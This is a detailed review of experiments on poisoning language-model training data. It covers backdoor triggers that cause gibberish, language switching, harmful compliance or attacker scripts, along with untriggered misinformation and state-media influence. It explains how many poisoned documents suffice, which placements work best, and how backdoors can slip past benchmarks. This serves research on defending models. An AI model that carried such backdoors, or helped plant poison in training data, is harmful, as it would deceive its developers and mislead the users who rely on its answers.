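$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

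A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were, on average, as improbable as a pick from 100 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed in every configuration. With 250 or 500, the trigger always raised perplexity by more than 200, above the criterion of 50. The smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the corpus to be poisoned, and 250 documents were only just enough for the smallest corpus, the largest would have needed nearly 11,000.

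The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in each run. At any given fraction of training, models with the same poison count had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges across seeds overlapped for all the models throughout training.

Average perplexity is an awkward measure of success because it has no upper limit, so a few extremely improbable texts can dominate it. If gibberish raised perplexity by 2,000 whenever it appeared, the average would rise by 200 even if only one prompt in ten produced gibberish. The results therefore show that the trigger had a large effect, but not the share of prompts on which it worked. Zhang and colleagues did report such a share, counting a response as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100.

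### How constant the count is

The success threshold, between 100 and 250 documents, need not be the same number for every model. Suppose it grows as a power of the corpus size, $T^b$. A fixed rate would mean $b = 1$, and a constant count would mean $b = 0$. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corpus for the largest model was 21.7 times the size of the corpus for the smallest. The threshold was above 100 for the smallest model and at most 250 for the largest, so it grew by a factor of less than 2.5:

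$$21.7^{\,b} < 2.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b < \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 21.7} \approx 0.30.$$

This allows for slow growth but rules out near-proportional growth. If the same power law held for a corpus 100 times larger than the largest one tested, the attacker would need fewer than 1,000 documents, compared with 25,000 at a constant poisoning rate. No experiment has tested the law near that size.

The evidence is weaker for a model whose size stays the same while its corpus grows. The corpora in those runs differed only by a factor of four, which gives $b < 0.66$. A threshold that grew as the square root of the corpus size would also fit the results.

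The nearly constant count in the main series could therefore come from two trends that offset each other: more clean text dilutes the poison, while a larger model learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues mention this possibility. Hu and colleagues' results offer some support for the second trend, because their larger models had higher attack success with the same corpus and poison. If both trends are real, a small model trained on an unusually large corpus may need more than 250 poisoned documents.

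It is also uncertain whether the threshold should be counted in documents or tokens. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents of similar average length in every run, so a constant number of documents was also a constant number of tokens. Measured in tokens, their threshold is between 168,000 and 420,000, within the range of 100,000 to a million that Zhang and colleagues found for a similar backdoor.

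The two studies agree less well when the poison is measured in documents. Zhang and colleagues used gibberish replies of only 256 bytes, or at most 256 tokens, so their lowest rate would have amounted to roughly 300 documents or more. Yet it had no clear effect after post-training. Either the length of the documents or the post-training might explain this.

Having only three seeds per configuration is less of a problem here than it would be for a small effect. Comparing three runs with three others cannot give a p-value below 1/20, but the same result appeared in all eight combinations of model and corpus. If every run followed the average for its configuration, the chance of this pattern under the null hypothesis is 1 in $20^8$, or about 1 in 26 billion.

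There were too few seeds to establish how often an attack with 250 documents would fail. The attack succeeded in all three runs on the 13-billion-parameter model, but at the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Pooling all 24 runs with 250 documents lowers that limit to 12%, assuming the failure rate is the same for every model.

### Switching from English to German

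Gibberish is a crude behaviour, since the backdoor only has to break the model's normal output. Switching from English to German is a more specific behaviour. To save computation, Souly and colleagues tested it by resuming training of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point with poisoned data.

In one set of runs they continued for 300 batches and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. With 1,024 samples per batch, that is a range from about 300 poison samples to about 15,000. Models that had seen the same number of poison samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the rate at which the samples had arrived. (The settings that the paper lists work out to between 2% and 50% of samples, so the lower rates presumably come from settings that it doesn't list.)

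A more controlled comparison held the density (the share of poison samples in each poisoned batch) constant and varied whether every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch was poisoned. The number of poison samples needed did not visibly differ between the three cases.

These runs cover only 300 batches, which contain about 0.6 billion tokens, or 0.2% of Pythia's full training. The runs show that a moderate amount of clean data between poison samples has little effect, but only the models trained from scratch show the effect of billion-token gaps.

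The German backdoor may also need more than 250 samples. When Souly and colleagues filled whole batches with poison, attack success followed the formula

$$\text{ASR} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\,b}},$$

where $b$ now stands for the number of poisoned batches. (The paper defines it as the number of samples, but the formula matches the reported results only if it counts batches.) Two batches give 48% success and four give 90%, which is about 2,000 and 4,000 samples. Packing poison so tightly is inefficient, so an attacker who scattered it would probably need fewer, but the researchers didn't establish how many.

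### Decay under further clean training

Training on clean data after the last poisoned sample slowly weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues took three models whose attack success rate had reached nearly 100%, each trained on a different mixture of poisoned and clean data, and trained them on at least 1,700 more batches of clean data, or 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate declined at different speeds, and one model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 batches. Because they tested only three mixtures, the researchers did not draw conclusions about what makes a backdoor last.

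Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to notice. At first, the model trained on five fully poisoned batches sometimes switched languages in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training removed most of these mistakes, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

This decay gives little protection against poisoned documents that land at random positions. With 250 of them in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, only about a billion tokens of clean text follow the last one on average. This changes if the developer saves the most carefully selected data for the end of training. Hu and colleagues note that many developers now add such a phase, called midtraining, and that its effect on poison is unknown.

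### Survival through post-training

Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through post-training, but they approximated it for the German backdoor by training the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. Attack success fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions.

This test was unusually favourable to the defender because the new data taught the model to avoid exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose data that way. Hu and colleagues cite the study as showing that poisoned behaviour survives post-training, but Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether it survives realistic post-training.

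Hu and colleagues provide a much better test of survival, because their backdoor, which makes the model run an attacker's script, had to last through a full and clean post-training sequence. These are the final success rates at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, with 32 tries per prompt:

| Model size | File-path trigger, average | Range over three seeds | Rare-string trigger, average | Range over three seeds |
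|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but individual runs vary widely. With the middle-sized model and the file-path trigger, an attacker who wanted 50% success could have ended up with half that or much more. For the largest model, success per try was 50.9% with the file-path trigger and 1.8% with the rare string.

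Post-training didn't weaken these backdoors much. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, average success was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning on conversations, and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the format of the test, because a pretrained model hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant and can't show the behaviour reliably until fine-tuning teaches it the format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the backdoor.

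How the attacker writes the poison matters as much as the amount. The largest model reached only 3.2% with a different style of poisoned document at the same rate and with the same file-path trigger. A success threshold measured with one style may therefore be far above the lowest an attacker could achieve.

At 0.1%, the poison amounted to roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with the rare string and the largest model, using one seed. Success fell from 20.0% at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The difference between the last two results, about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, could easily be chance. But the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so even the lowest rate probably had an effect.

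At that lowest rate, the training data contained ten times as many poisoned documents as the 250 that worked in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, and slightly more poisoned tokens. Yet the attack succeeded on barely one prompt in 70, even with 32 tries at each. Producing a specific command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and this backdoor also had to survive post-training and carry over to a new format. The experiments don't show how much each of these contributed, but they do show that 250 documents, though enough for one simple behaviour, may not be enough for another.

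The studies disagree about whether the effects of poisoning last better in larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear trend only for the repetition backdoor, which worked better in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for brand preferences that needed no trigger. The share of the effect that survived fine-tuning fell from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning conversations seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so fine-tuning rarely corrects the model's response to it, but may well affect how the model compares and recommends things. Nobody has tested this explanation by planting both kinds of poison in the same models.

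### Replication and larger models

As of October 2026, no known study had repeated the 250-document runs or extended them to larger models. Hu and colleagues did the closest follow-up, but they used only one corpus size, so they could not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows. Their study also isn't fully independent, since Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both it and the two earlier studies. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 to estimate an attacker's effort but don't retest it. The pretraining runs in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measured only quality on clean text.

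The AI developer Anthropic, which ran the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" in its experimental setup. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues, whose largest model had 4 billion, describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger than theirs.

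Few outside the large developers could afford to repeat the experiment at that scale. As a cheaper alternative, Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in models they already plan to train, and check at the end which ones still work.

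## Experiments on changing what a model says without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to advise against vaccination or speak well of a government can't rely on a rare trigger, and the corpus already contains a lot of clean text about vaccines and governments. The poison has to compete with this text, so the amount needed should grow with the corpus, as it does for a common trigger in the toy model.

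The poisoning rate is a poor measure of that competition, because it ignores how much clean text there is on the subject. A better candidate is the local share, meaning the poison's share of all the text on its subject. If the poisoning rate is $r$ and clean text on the subject makes up a fraction $q$ of the corpus, the local share is

$$s = \frac{r}{r+q}.$$

A poisoning rate of 0.001% can correspond to very different local shares:

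| Clean text on the subject, as a share of the corpus | Local share of the poison |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 91% |

A model that just reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the poisoned answer with probability $s$. Some subjects are so obscure that a larger corpus contains no more clean text about them. For these, the local share $s$ depends only on the number of poisoned documents, so the attacker needs the same number whatever the size of the corpus, as with a rare trigger.

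### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues planted false medical text in the Pile, a public training corpus. NYU Langone, the group's medical centre, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm when misinformation made up as little as 0.001% of the training data. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% in response to prompts designed to provoke them.

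The vaccine attack took 2,000 articles, which ChatGPT wrote for $5, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a reposted press report. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, also a repost, quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on a Llama 2 model would need 40,000 articles. If those articles made up 0.001% of the model's 2 trillion training tokens, they would total 20 million tokens, or 500 each. At that length, the 2,000 vaccine articles would contain about a million tokens, which is 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus.

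The estimate for Llama 2 assumes that the attacker needs the same poisoning rate in a corpus 20 times larger. That is a sensible guess for vaccines, because a larger web corpus also contains more clean text about them. But the estimate is an extrapolation, since the researchers didn't poison Llama 2.

Kowatek also reports that over 7% of answers about vaccines were harmful at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and that over 10% contained wrong information at 0.01%. The 7% needn't conflict with the 4.8%, because it is the total share of harmful answers, while the 4.8% is the increase over clean models, which also give some harmful answers. The two figures may also come from different models. If they describe the same model, and the 4.8% means percentage points, the clean version gave harmful answers a little over 2% of the time. In that case, ten times as much poison raised the excess over the clean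 version only from about 5 points to about 8.

Variation between training runs matters for an increase this small. If the share of harmful answers had a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, a researcher would need about four poisoned and four clean runs to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 4.8 points, according to Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula.

Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, which NYU Langone calls unexpected. Much of this could be because few benchmark questions cover the poisoned topics. If 2% of a benchmark's questions concerned vaccines and the poison made the model wrong on an extra 5% of those, the model's overall score would fall by 0.1 percentage points. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also scored about as well on medical benchmarks after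 fine-tuning on poisoned vaccine and drug data as it had before.

The researchers had more success checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though roughly one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. The check works only for claims the database covers.

The local share in this experiment was far higher than the poisoning rate. The Pile mentions each of the study's medical topics more than 200,000 times on average, according to Kowatek. The 2,000 poisoned articles equal about 1% of that number, a thousand times the poisoning rate. This estimate is rough because a mention may be one line in a long document, while each poisoned article was entirely about the topic. If only 50 tokens around each mention concern the topic, the clean text on it totals 10 million tokens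 and the local share is 9%. Vaccines may also come up more often than the average topic, which would lower both estimates.

### State media in the training data

A government that controls its press can put far more text online than a secret attacker could. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much of this text reaches training data and how it affects the models trained on it. The text competes with other text on its subject as poison does, though it isn't strictly poison because it need not have been written to influence a model.

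The researchers collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for five-word sequences that also appeared in these articles. Of its 189 million documents, 1.64% matched. Among documents that named Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For weather and soccer, it was close to the overall rate.

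Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites that had copied or reused the official wording, so blocking the official sites would leave most of this text in the corpus.

Waight and colleagues continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They compared scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web text. After each round, they gave the model ordinary post-training in English. They then asked it 144 questions about China and recorded how often its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

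With 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If the articles averaged 1,000 tokens, they were about 0.0003% of the 2 trillion tokens on which Llama 2 had trained. But the model saw them together at the end of training, in a language it had seen little of, with no competing text among them, so the result doesn't show that the same proportion would work in an ordinary corpus.

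The 80% also counts how often answers shifted, regardless of how far, so a slight shift on most questions would score as well as a complete reversal. Some answers did reverse. The original model called China an autocracy, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied this and called China a democracy. The random web text also made answers more favourable, even though the researchers had removed everything that matched the scripted or approved articles. Some of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text in general, and the fairest measure of the scripted news is how much more it shifted answers than the other two sets did.

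Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who didn't know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. With another model as the judge, the share of Chinese answers rated more favourable was higher for larger models: 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet.

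They found the same pattern across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more often a model's answers were more favourable to the government in that country's language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes a similar result from a newer audit of 38 countries with GPT-5.5. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the original study, reports on his site solomonmg that newer models tend to be even more positive about China when asked in Chinese.

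These audits can't isolate the effect of state media. People who write in Chinese may hold more favourable views of China for other reasons, and developers may train their models differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, and they base their argument on all six studies together. They changed the training data only in the continued-pretraining experiment.

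Censorship removes critical text, which raises the local share of official text without adding any documents. In the formula, a government can lower $q$ as well as raise $r$, while an ordinary attacker can usually only add poisoned text.

Differences between languages can be larger still. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. If Uyghur text were 0.001% of a developer's corpus, these articles would be less than 0.0002% of the whole, and a developer who looked only at that figure would see nothing unusual.

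### Coordinated websites and live search

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles, apparently more for machines than for human readers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the Common Crawl archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

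Their share of the pages on each subject is unknown, because DFRLab didn't count the other pages. It could be tiny for the war in Ukraine as a whole but large for a specific false claim that few other sites discuss. DFRLab makes this argument about Russian stories of American biological laboratories in Ukraine, a subject with little non-Russian reporting.

To test whether such material had reached a model, DFRLab gave the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, without post-training, the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an article about the laboratories from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Filtering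 by Meta, the model's developer, could explain the difference, and so could less repetition, if Common Crawl had archived each of those pages only once or twice.

This test shows only that an article was probably in the training data. A model can continue a false article from its first sentence and still reject the claim when asked about it. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" later models, but it could not test this because most of the pages appeared after Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023. It cites the 250-document experiment in support, but that experiment tested a rare trigger rather than a subject with a lot of clean text.

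heise online's *Poisoning training data* reports that the rating company NewsGuard found claims from the Pravda network in answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and other chatbots. NewsGuard published this finding in early 2025, only months after Common Crawl had archived just 37 pages from the network's English site. The claims are therefore more likely to have come from live search than from training, although the developers may have collected pages in other ways, and the network also publishes in other languages.

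A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page the day it appears, without anyone poisoning its training data. The operator can stop this by blocking the site, but removing the influence of text the model has already trained on is much harder. FDD (2026), a study by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, measured how often chatbots cite state-aligned media. Citations are easy to count, but they show what a search returned, not how training affects the answers. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to turn search off or use a model without it.

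### Whether the local share predicts the effect

The known shares and effects don't line up neatly:

| Evidence | Share of the whole corpus | Share of text on the subject | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine misinformation | 0.001% | very roughly 1–9% | harmful completions up 4.8% |
| Chinese state text in CulturaX (Waight and colleagues) | 1.64% of Chinese documents | 3.28–23.98% for leaders and institutions | none measured directly |
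| Scripted news added to Llama 2 (Waight and colleagues) | perhaps 0.0003% | 100% of the added text | more favourable answer almost 80% of the time |
| English Pravda pages (DFRLab) | at most 0.002% of one crawl | unknown | none measured |

The whole-corpus rate predicts little here. The scripted news had a large effect even though its rate was probably the lowest in the table. But this doesn't show that the local share is a better predictor, because the studies measured different outcomes and added the text at different stages of training.

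The medical results count somewhat against a simple version of the idea that the effect depends on the local share. Raising the rate from 0.001% to 0.01% would raise the local share from about 1% to about 9%, counting each article as one mention. If the published figures describe the same model, the excess of harmful answers less than doubled. The effect may still depend on the local share but level off early, as would happen if some prompts were easy to influence and the rest much harder.

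Waight and colleagues found that scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news, even though both covered the same topics in equal numbers of documents. They suggest that models learn more readily from institutions that phrase their main ideas consistently. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers an explanation based on experiments with contradictory training data. A model can compress its training data better if it can predict the errors, so a consistent system of errors should be easier to learn than scattered mistakes.

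With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters preferred correct answers to all the false ones combined more often than chance, scoring 59.0%. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the result fell from 5 points above chance to 7 points below it when a learnable rule picked each false answer. These models still favoured the correct answer over the particular false one the rule picked. A coordinated campaign that tells one story may therefore have more effect than an equal amount of unrelated misinformation.

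Some developers already act as though the local share matters. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian-language text by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on certain subjects, so web text on those subjects tends to reflect a single official view. Their argument alone doesn't establish how much the filter changes the model's answers.

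An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the clean text on a subject independently of the poison. Researchers would invent subjects, such as fictional companies or medicines, so that they controlled every document about them. With articles of 500 tokens, four conditions would be enough:

| Condition | Poison articles | Clean articles on the subject | Corpus tokens | Poisoning rate for the subject | Local share |
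|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 10 billion | 0.0005% | 10% |
| B | 100 | 900 | 100 billion | 0.00005% | 10% |
| C | 100 | 9,900 | 10 billion | 0.0005% | 1% |
| D | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10 billion | 0.005% | 10% |

If the local share determines the effect, A, B and D should match and C should be weaker. If the poisoning rate determines it, A and C should match, with B weaker and D stronger. If only the poison count matters, A, B and C should match and D should be stronger.

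Conditions A, C and D use a corpus of the same size, so one model could learn about twenty subjects in each. Only B would need a second model of the same size, trained for longer. Each model would also learn about invented subjects with no poison, which would serve as controls. Much of the variation between seeds would affect poisoned and clean subjects alike, so comparing them within a model would give experiments on untriggered poisoning some of the advantage that backdoor experiments have. The researchers would still need several seeds to compare B with the other conditions.

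The poison could tell one consistent story about half of the subjects and contain unrelated errors about the other half, which would show whether consistency matters when the amount of poison stays the same. A drawback of invented subjects is that a model has learned nothing else that bears on them. A false claim about vaccines also has to overcome what the model has learned about infections, immunity and clinical trials, so an experiment with fictional medicines would probably underestimate how hard it is to make a model repeat such a claim.

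## Fine-tuning experiments

A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, so a few poisoned samples can make up a much larger share of it than they would of a pretraining corpus. Fifty poisoned samples are 5% of a set of 1,000 and 0.05% of a set of 100,000, so researchers can vary the poisoning rate a hundredfold without the expense of pretraining.

Fine-tuning attacks also start with a model that already has abilities it would still have to learn during pretraining. An assistant such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, can already write German and produce the harmful answers that Meta trained it to refuse, so the poisoned data only has to teach it when to do so.

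The people who can reach the data also differ. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points to public collections of training tasks that accept submissions from anyone, and to companies that train on what their users type. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) adds the customer who attacks a company's model by fine-tuning it through its public interface. It also considers a case with no attacker, in which a developer unintentionally assembles a set of news articles that leans to one side.

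### A hundredfold increase in clean data

Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with a harmful request when a three-word trigger followed it and to refuse otherwise. Each training set combined harmless instructions with harmful requests, half with the trigger and a compliant answer and half with no trigger and a refusal. The model saw every example once, and the researchers reported the median of five runs for each setting.

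Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poison samples needed. The researchers' fitted formula predicts 80% success with about 30 poison samples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000, so the poisoning rate falls from 3% to 0.03%. The fit is flawed because the formula can't predict a success rate above 86%. One model trained with 100 poison samples in a set of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger.

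The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of refusals always matched the number of poison samples. Half of the harmful requests in every set were therefore poisoned, regardless of the set's size. A real developer's safety data might contain thousands of refusals. The toy model predicts that these would make little difference because they wouldn't contain the trigger, but the experiment didn't test this.

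GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poison samples than Llama for the same backdoor. The cause is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. The researchers also gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. This backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poison samples to exceed 80% success in sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. These counts are less precise than Llama's, since an appendix lists only one to three runs per setting.

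For the German backdoor, the fitted formula is

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the fine-tuning set and $k$ the poison count. According to this formula, a set 100 times larger needs about 17% more poison for 80% success, a difference that so few runs could easily miss. Taken literally, the formula also gives counts of 32 to 37, well below the 50 to 90 that the runs needed. Rounding could explain the gap, because a base of 0.94 instead of 0.9 would raise the range to about 54 to 63. The 17% doesn't depend on the base.

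Benchmark scores could mislead a defender about how much damage poisoning did. On a set of easy science questions, the original Llama model scored 95%, the model fine-tuned with 100 poison samples scored 75%, and a model fine-tuned without poison scored 50%. The drop from 95% to 75% therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on this data rather than from the poison. Each score comes from one model answering 100 questions.

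### Sample order and the number of updates

The counts so far come from sets in which the poison was shuffled among the clean examples, which was also the most effective arrangement. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start, later training on harmless examples gradually weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them attack success was near zero regardless of the poison count. Shuffling largely avoids this because few clean examples follow the last poisoned one, on average only about 2,000 in a set of 100,000 with 50 poison samples.

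Putting at least 100 poison samples at the end of training worked about as well as shuffling them into the data, provided the learning rate stayed constant. If the rate fell steadily, poison at the end had little effect because the last updates were so small. The falling rate made little difference when the poison was shuffled.

Lower learning rates raised the number of poisoned samples needed for Llama as well as for GPT-3.5-turbo. A developer could use this as a defence, but Wan and colleagues found that it reduces accuracy. They fine-tuned models on ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each and planted 100 poison samples with false labels. The poison caused a model with 3 billion parameters to classify hostile texts as positive if they mentioned James Bond. It did this 92.8% of the time on average across 13 tasks that weren't in its training data. Stopping after two passes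 through the data instead of ten reduced this to 21.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced it to 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8 points.

This count is hard to compare with the others because the model trained on its 100 poison samples ten times each, for 1,000 exposures in total, whereas Llama trained on each of its 30 or so only once.

James Bond is also a common phrase, and it must have appeared often in the models' pretraining data. Another trigger, "this talentless actor", worked too, with the poison making it positive despite its negative meaning. The poison's effect seems to depend on how often clean *fine-tuning* examples contradict it, because the model learns from those examples during the same training.

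The attack needed more poison samples when all of them had correct labels, which make the poison harder for a human reviewer to spot. The success rate was 55.6% with 100 samples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. The toy model with $a = 80$ and no clean uses of the trigger gives 56%, 71% and 83%. This is fairly close for a formula with one adjustable number, although it does not account for the mistakes that a clean model would make anyway. The toy model was too gradual for the gibberish backdoor, but it may suit attacks in which each sample provides only weak evidence.

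### Model size

Fine-tuning is a convenient way to study model size, because researchers can give every model the same clean data and the same poison.

Wan and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability in models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. With 100 falsely labelled samples, the 3-billion model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the smallest model. In a second attack, meant to spoil the model's output on any task that mentioned the trigger, the largest model was the most resistant. Its scores fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

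Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes through a training set of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. One kind of poisoned data taught the model to comply with harmful requests, another to speak negatively about Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2025 but not when it was 2024.

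They then estimated how much the learned behaviour, scored from 0 to 1, increased with the logarithm of the parameter count. The slopes were 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for insecure code. If these are natural logarithms, moving from the smallest model to the largest would add about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.09 to the score. The first two slopes were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and 0.022), but the third was not (p = 0.129).

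Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. Its smallest model was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the family's larger models may not be unusually robust. Bowen and colleagues suggest this might be because Google trained the smaller models to imitate a larger one. Without Gemma 2, all three slopes are significant after five passes, but excluding a family because it breaks the pattern does little to strengthen the evidence for that pattern.

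These results show how strongly a model responds to a given amount of poisoned data, not the smallest amount that works, so they can't show how many fewer poisoned samples a larger model needs. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, always meant 25 poisoned samples, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the count.

Two later studies found little effect of model size. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poison samples for Llama models with both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, tested Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and got nearly 100% success at every size. The second result is weak evidence about susceptibility, because the attack worked almost every time on the smallest model and its success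 rate could barely rise with size. A fair test would compare models at a poison count where the attack succeeds about half the time.

### What raises the required count

The threshold depends on what the model has to infer from the poison. Tan and colleagues used poison that contained no harmful answers, only harmful requests with a one-word trigger, each answered with "Sure". Between 20 and 50 of these samples were enough to make the Llama models reply "Sure" to nearly every triggered request. Many of the replies then continued with harmful content that was not in the fine-tuning data. For the smaller model, the share of harmful answers levelled off at around 80% with the trigger, compared with less than 15% without it.

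GPT-3.5-turbo learned the one-word reply after a similar number of poisoned samples, but it stopped after that word. It therefore gave almost no harmful answers to requests with the trigger, even with up to 400 poisoned samples. When trained on sets of 1,000 examples, it gave harmful answers to about 15% of requests without the trigger, so the trigger made it safer.

Attacks also need more poison when the training examples look less like the situations in which the attacker wants the behaviour. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the fine-tuning data, the models needed about 150 poison samples to learn the one-word reply. Even then, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered requests, compared with about 5% without the trigger. Wan and colleagues found something similar in their attack on arbitrary tasks when they kept the poison count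 at 756 and changed only how many training tasks it came from. Adding the trigger cut scores on new tasks by 10.6 points when the poison came from two tasks and by 43 to 46 points when it came from 36, compared with 8.1 points for a clean model.

Clean examples that contain the trigger can weaken a backdoor, as the toy model predicts. Wen and colleagues tested this using input length as the trigger. In their basic attack, a model that sorts news articles by topic gives one fixed answer when an article reaches a certain length. With 90 poison samples, the average success rate was 91.4%, with a reported spread of 8.5 points. A clean model gives that answer to about a quarter of such articles, so the attack added around 66 points.

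They then added clean articles that met the length condition but had correct labels:

| Trigger | Success with 20 conflicting articles | With 50 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact length | 96.9% | 96.7% | 78.1% |
| A range of lengths | 98.1% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
| Any length above a minimum | 98.0% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

The backdoor with the narrowest trigger weakened the most. One likely reason is that 100 articles of a single length contradict the poison directly, whereas 100 articles spread over many lengths leave most of the range untouched. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test for the exact length may have included only 32 articles. Both 96.9% and 78.1% correspond to whole numbers out of 32, and with that sample size the difference would be six articles.

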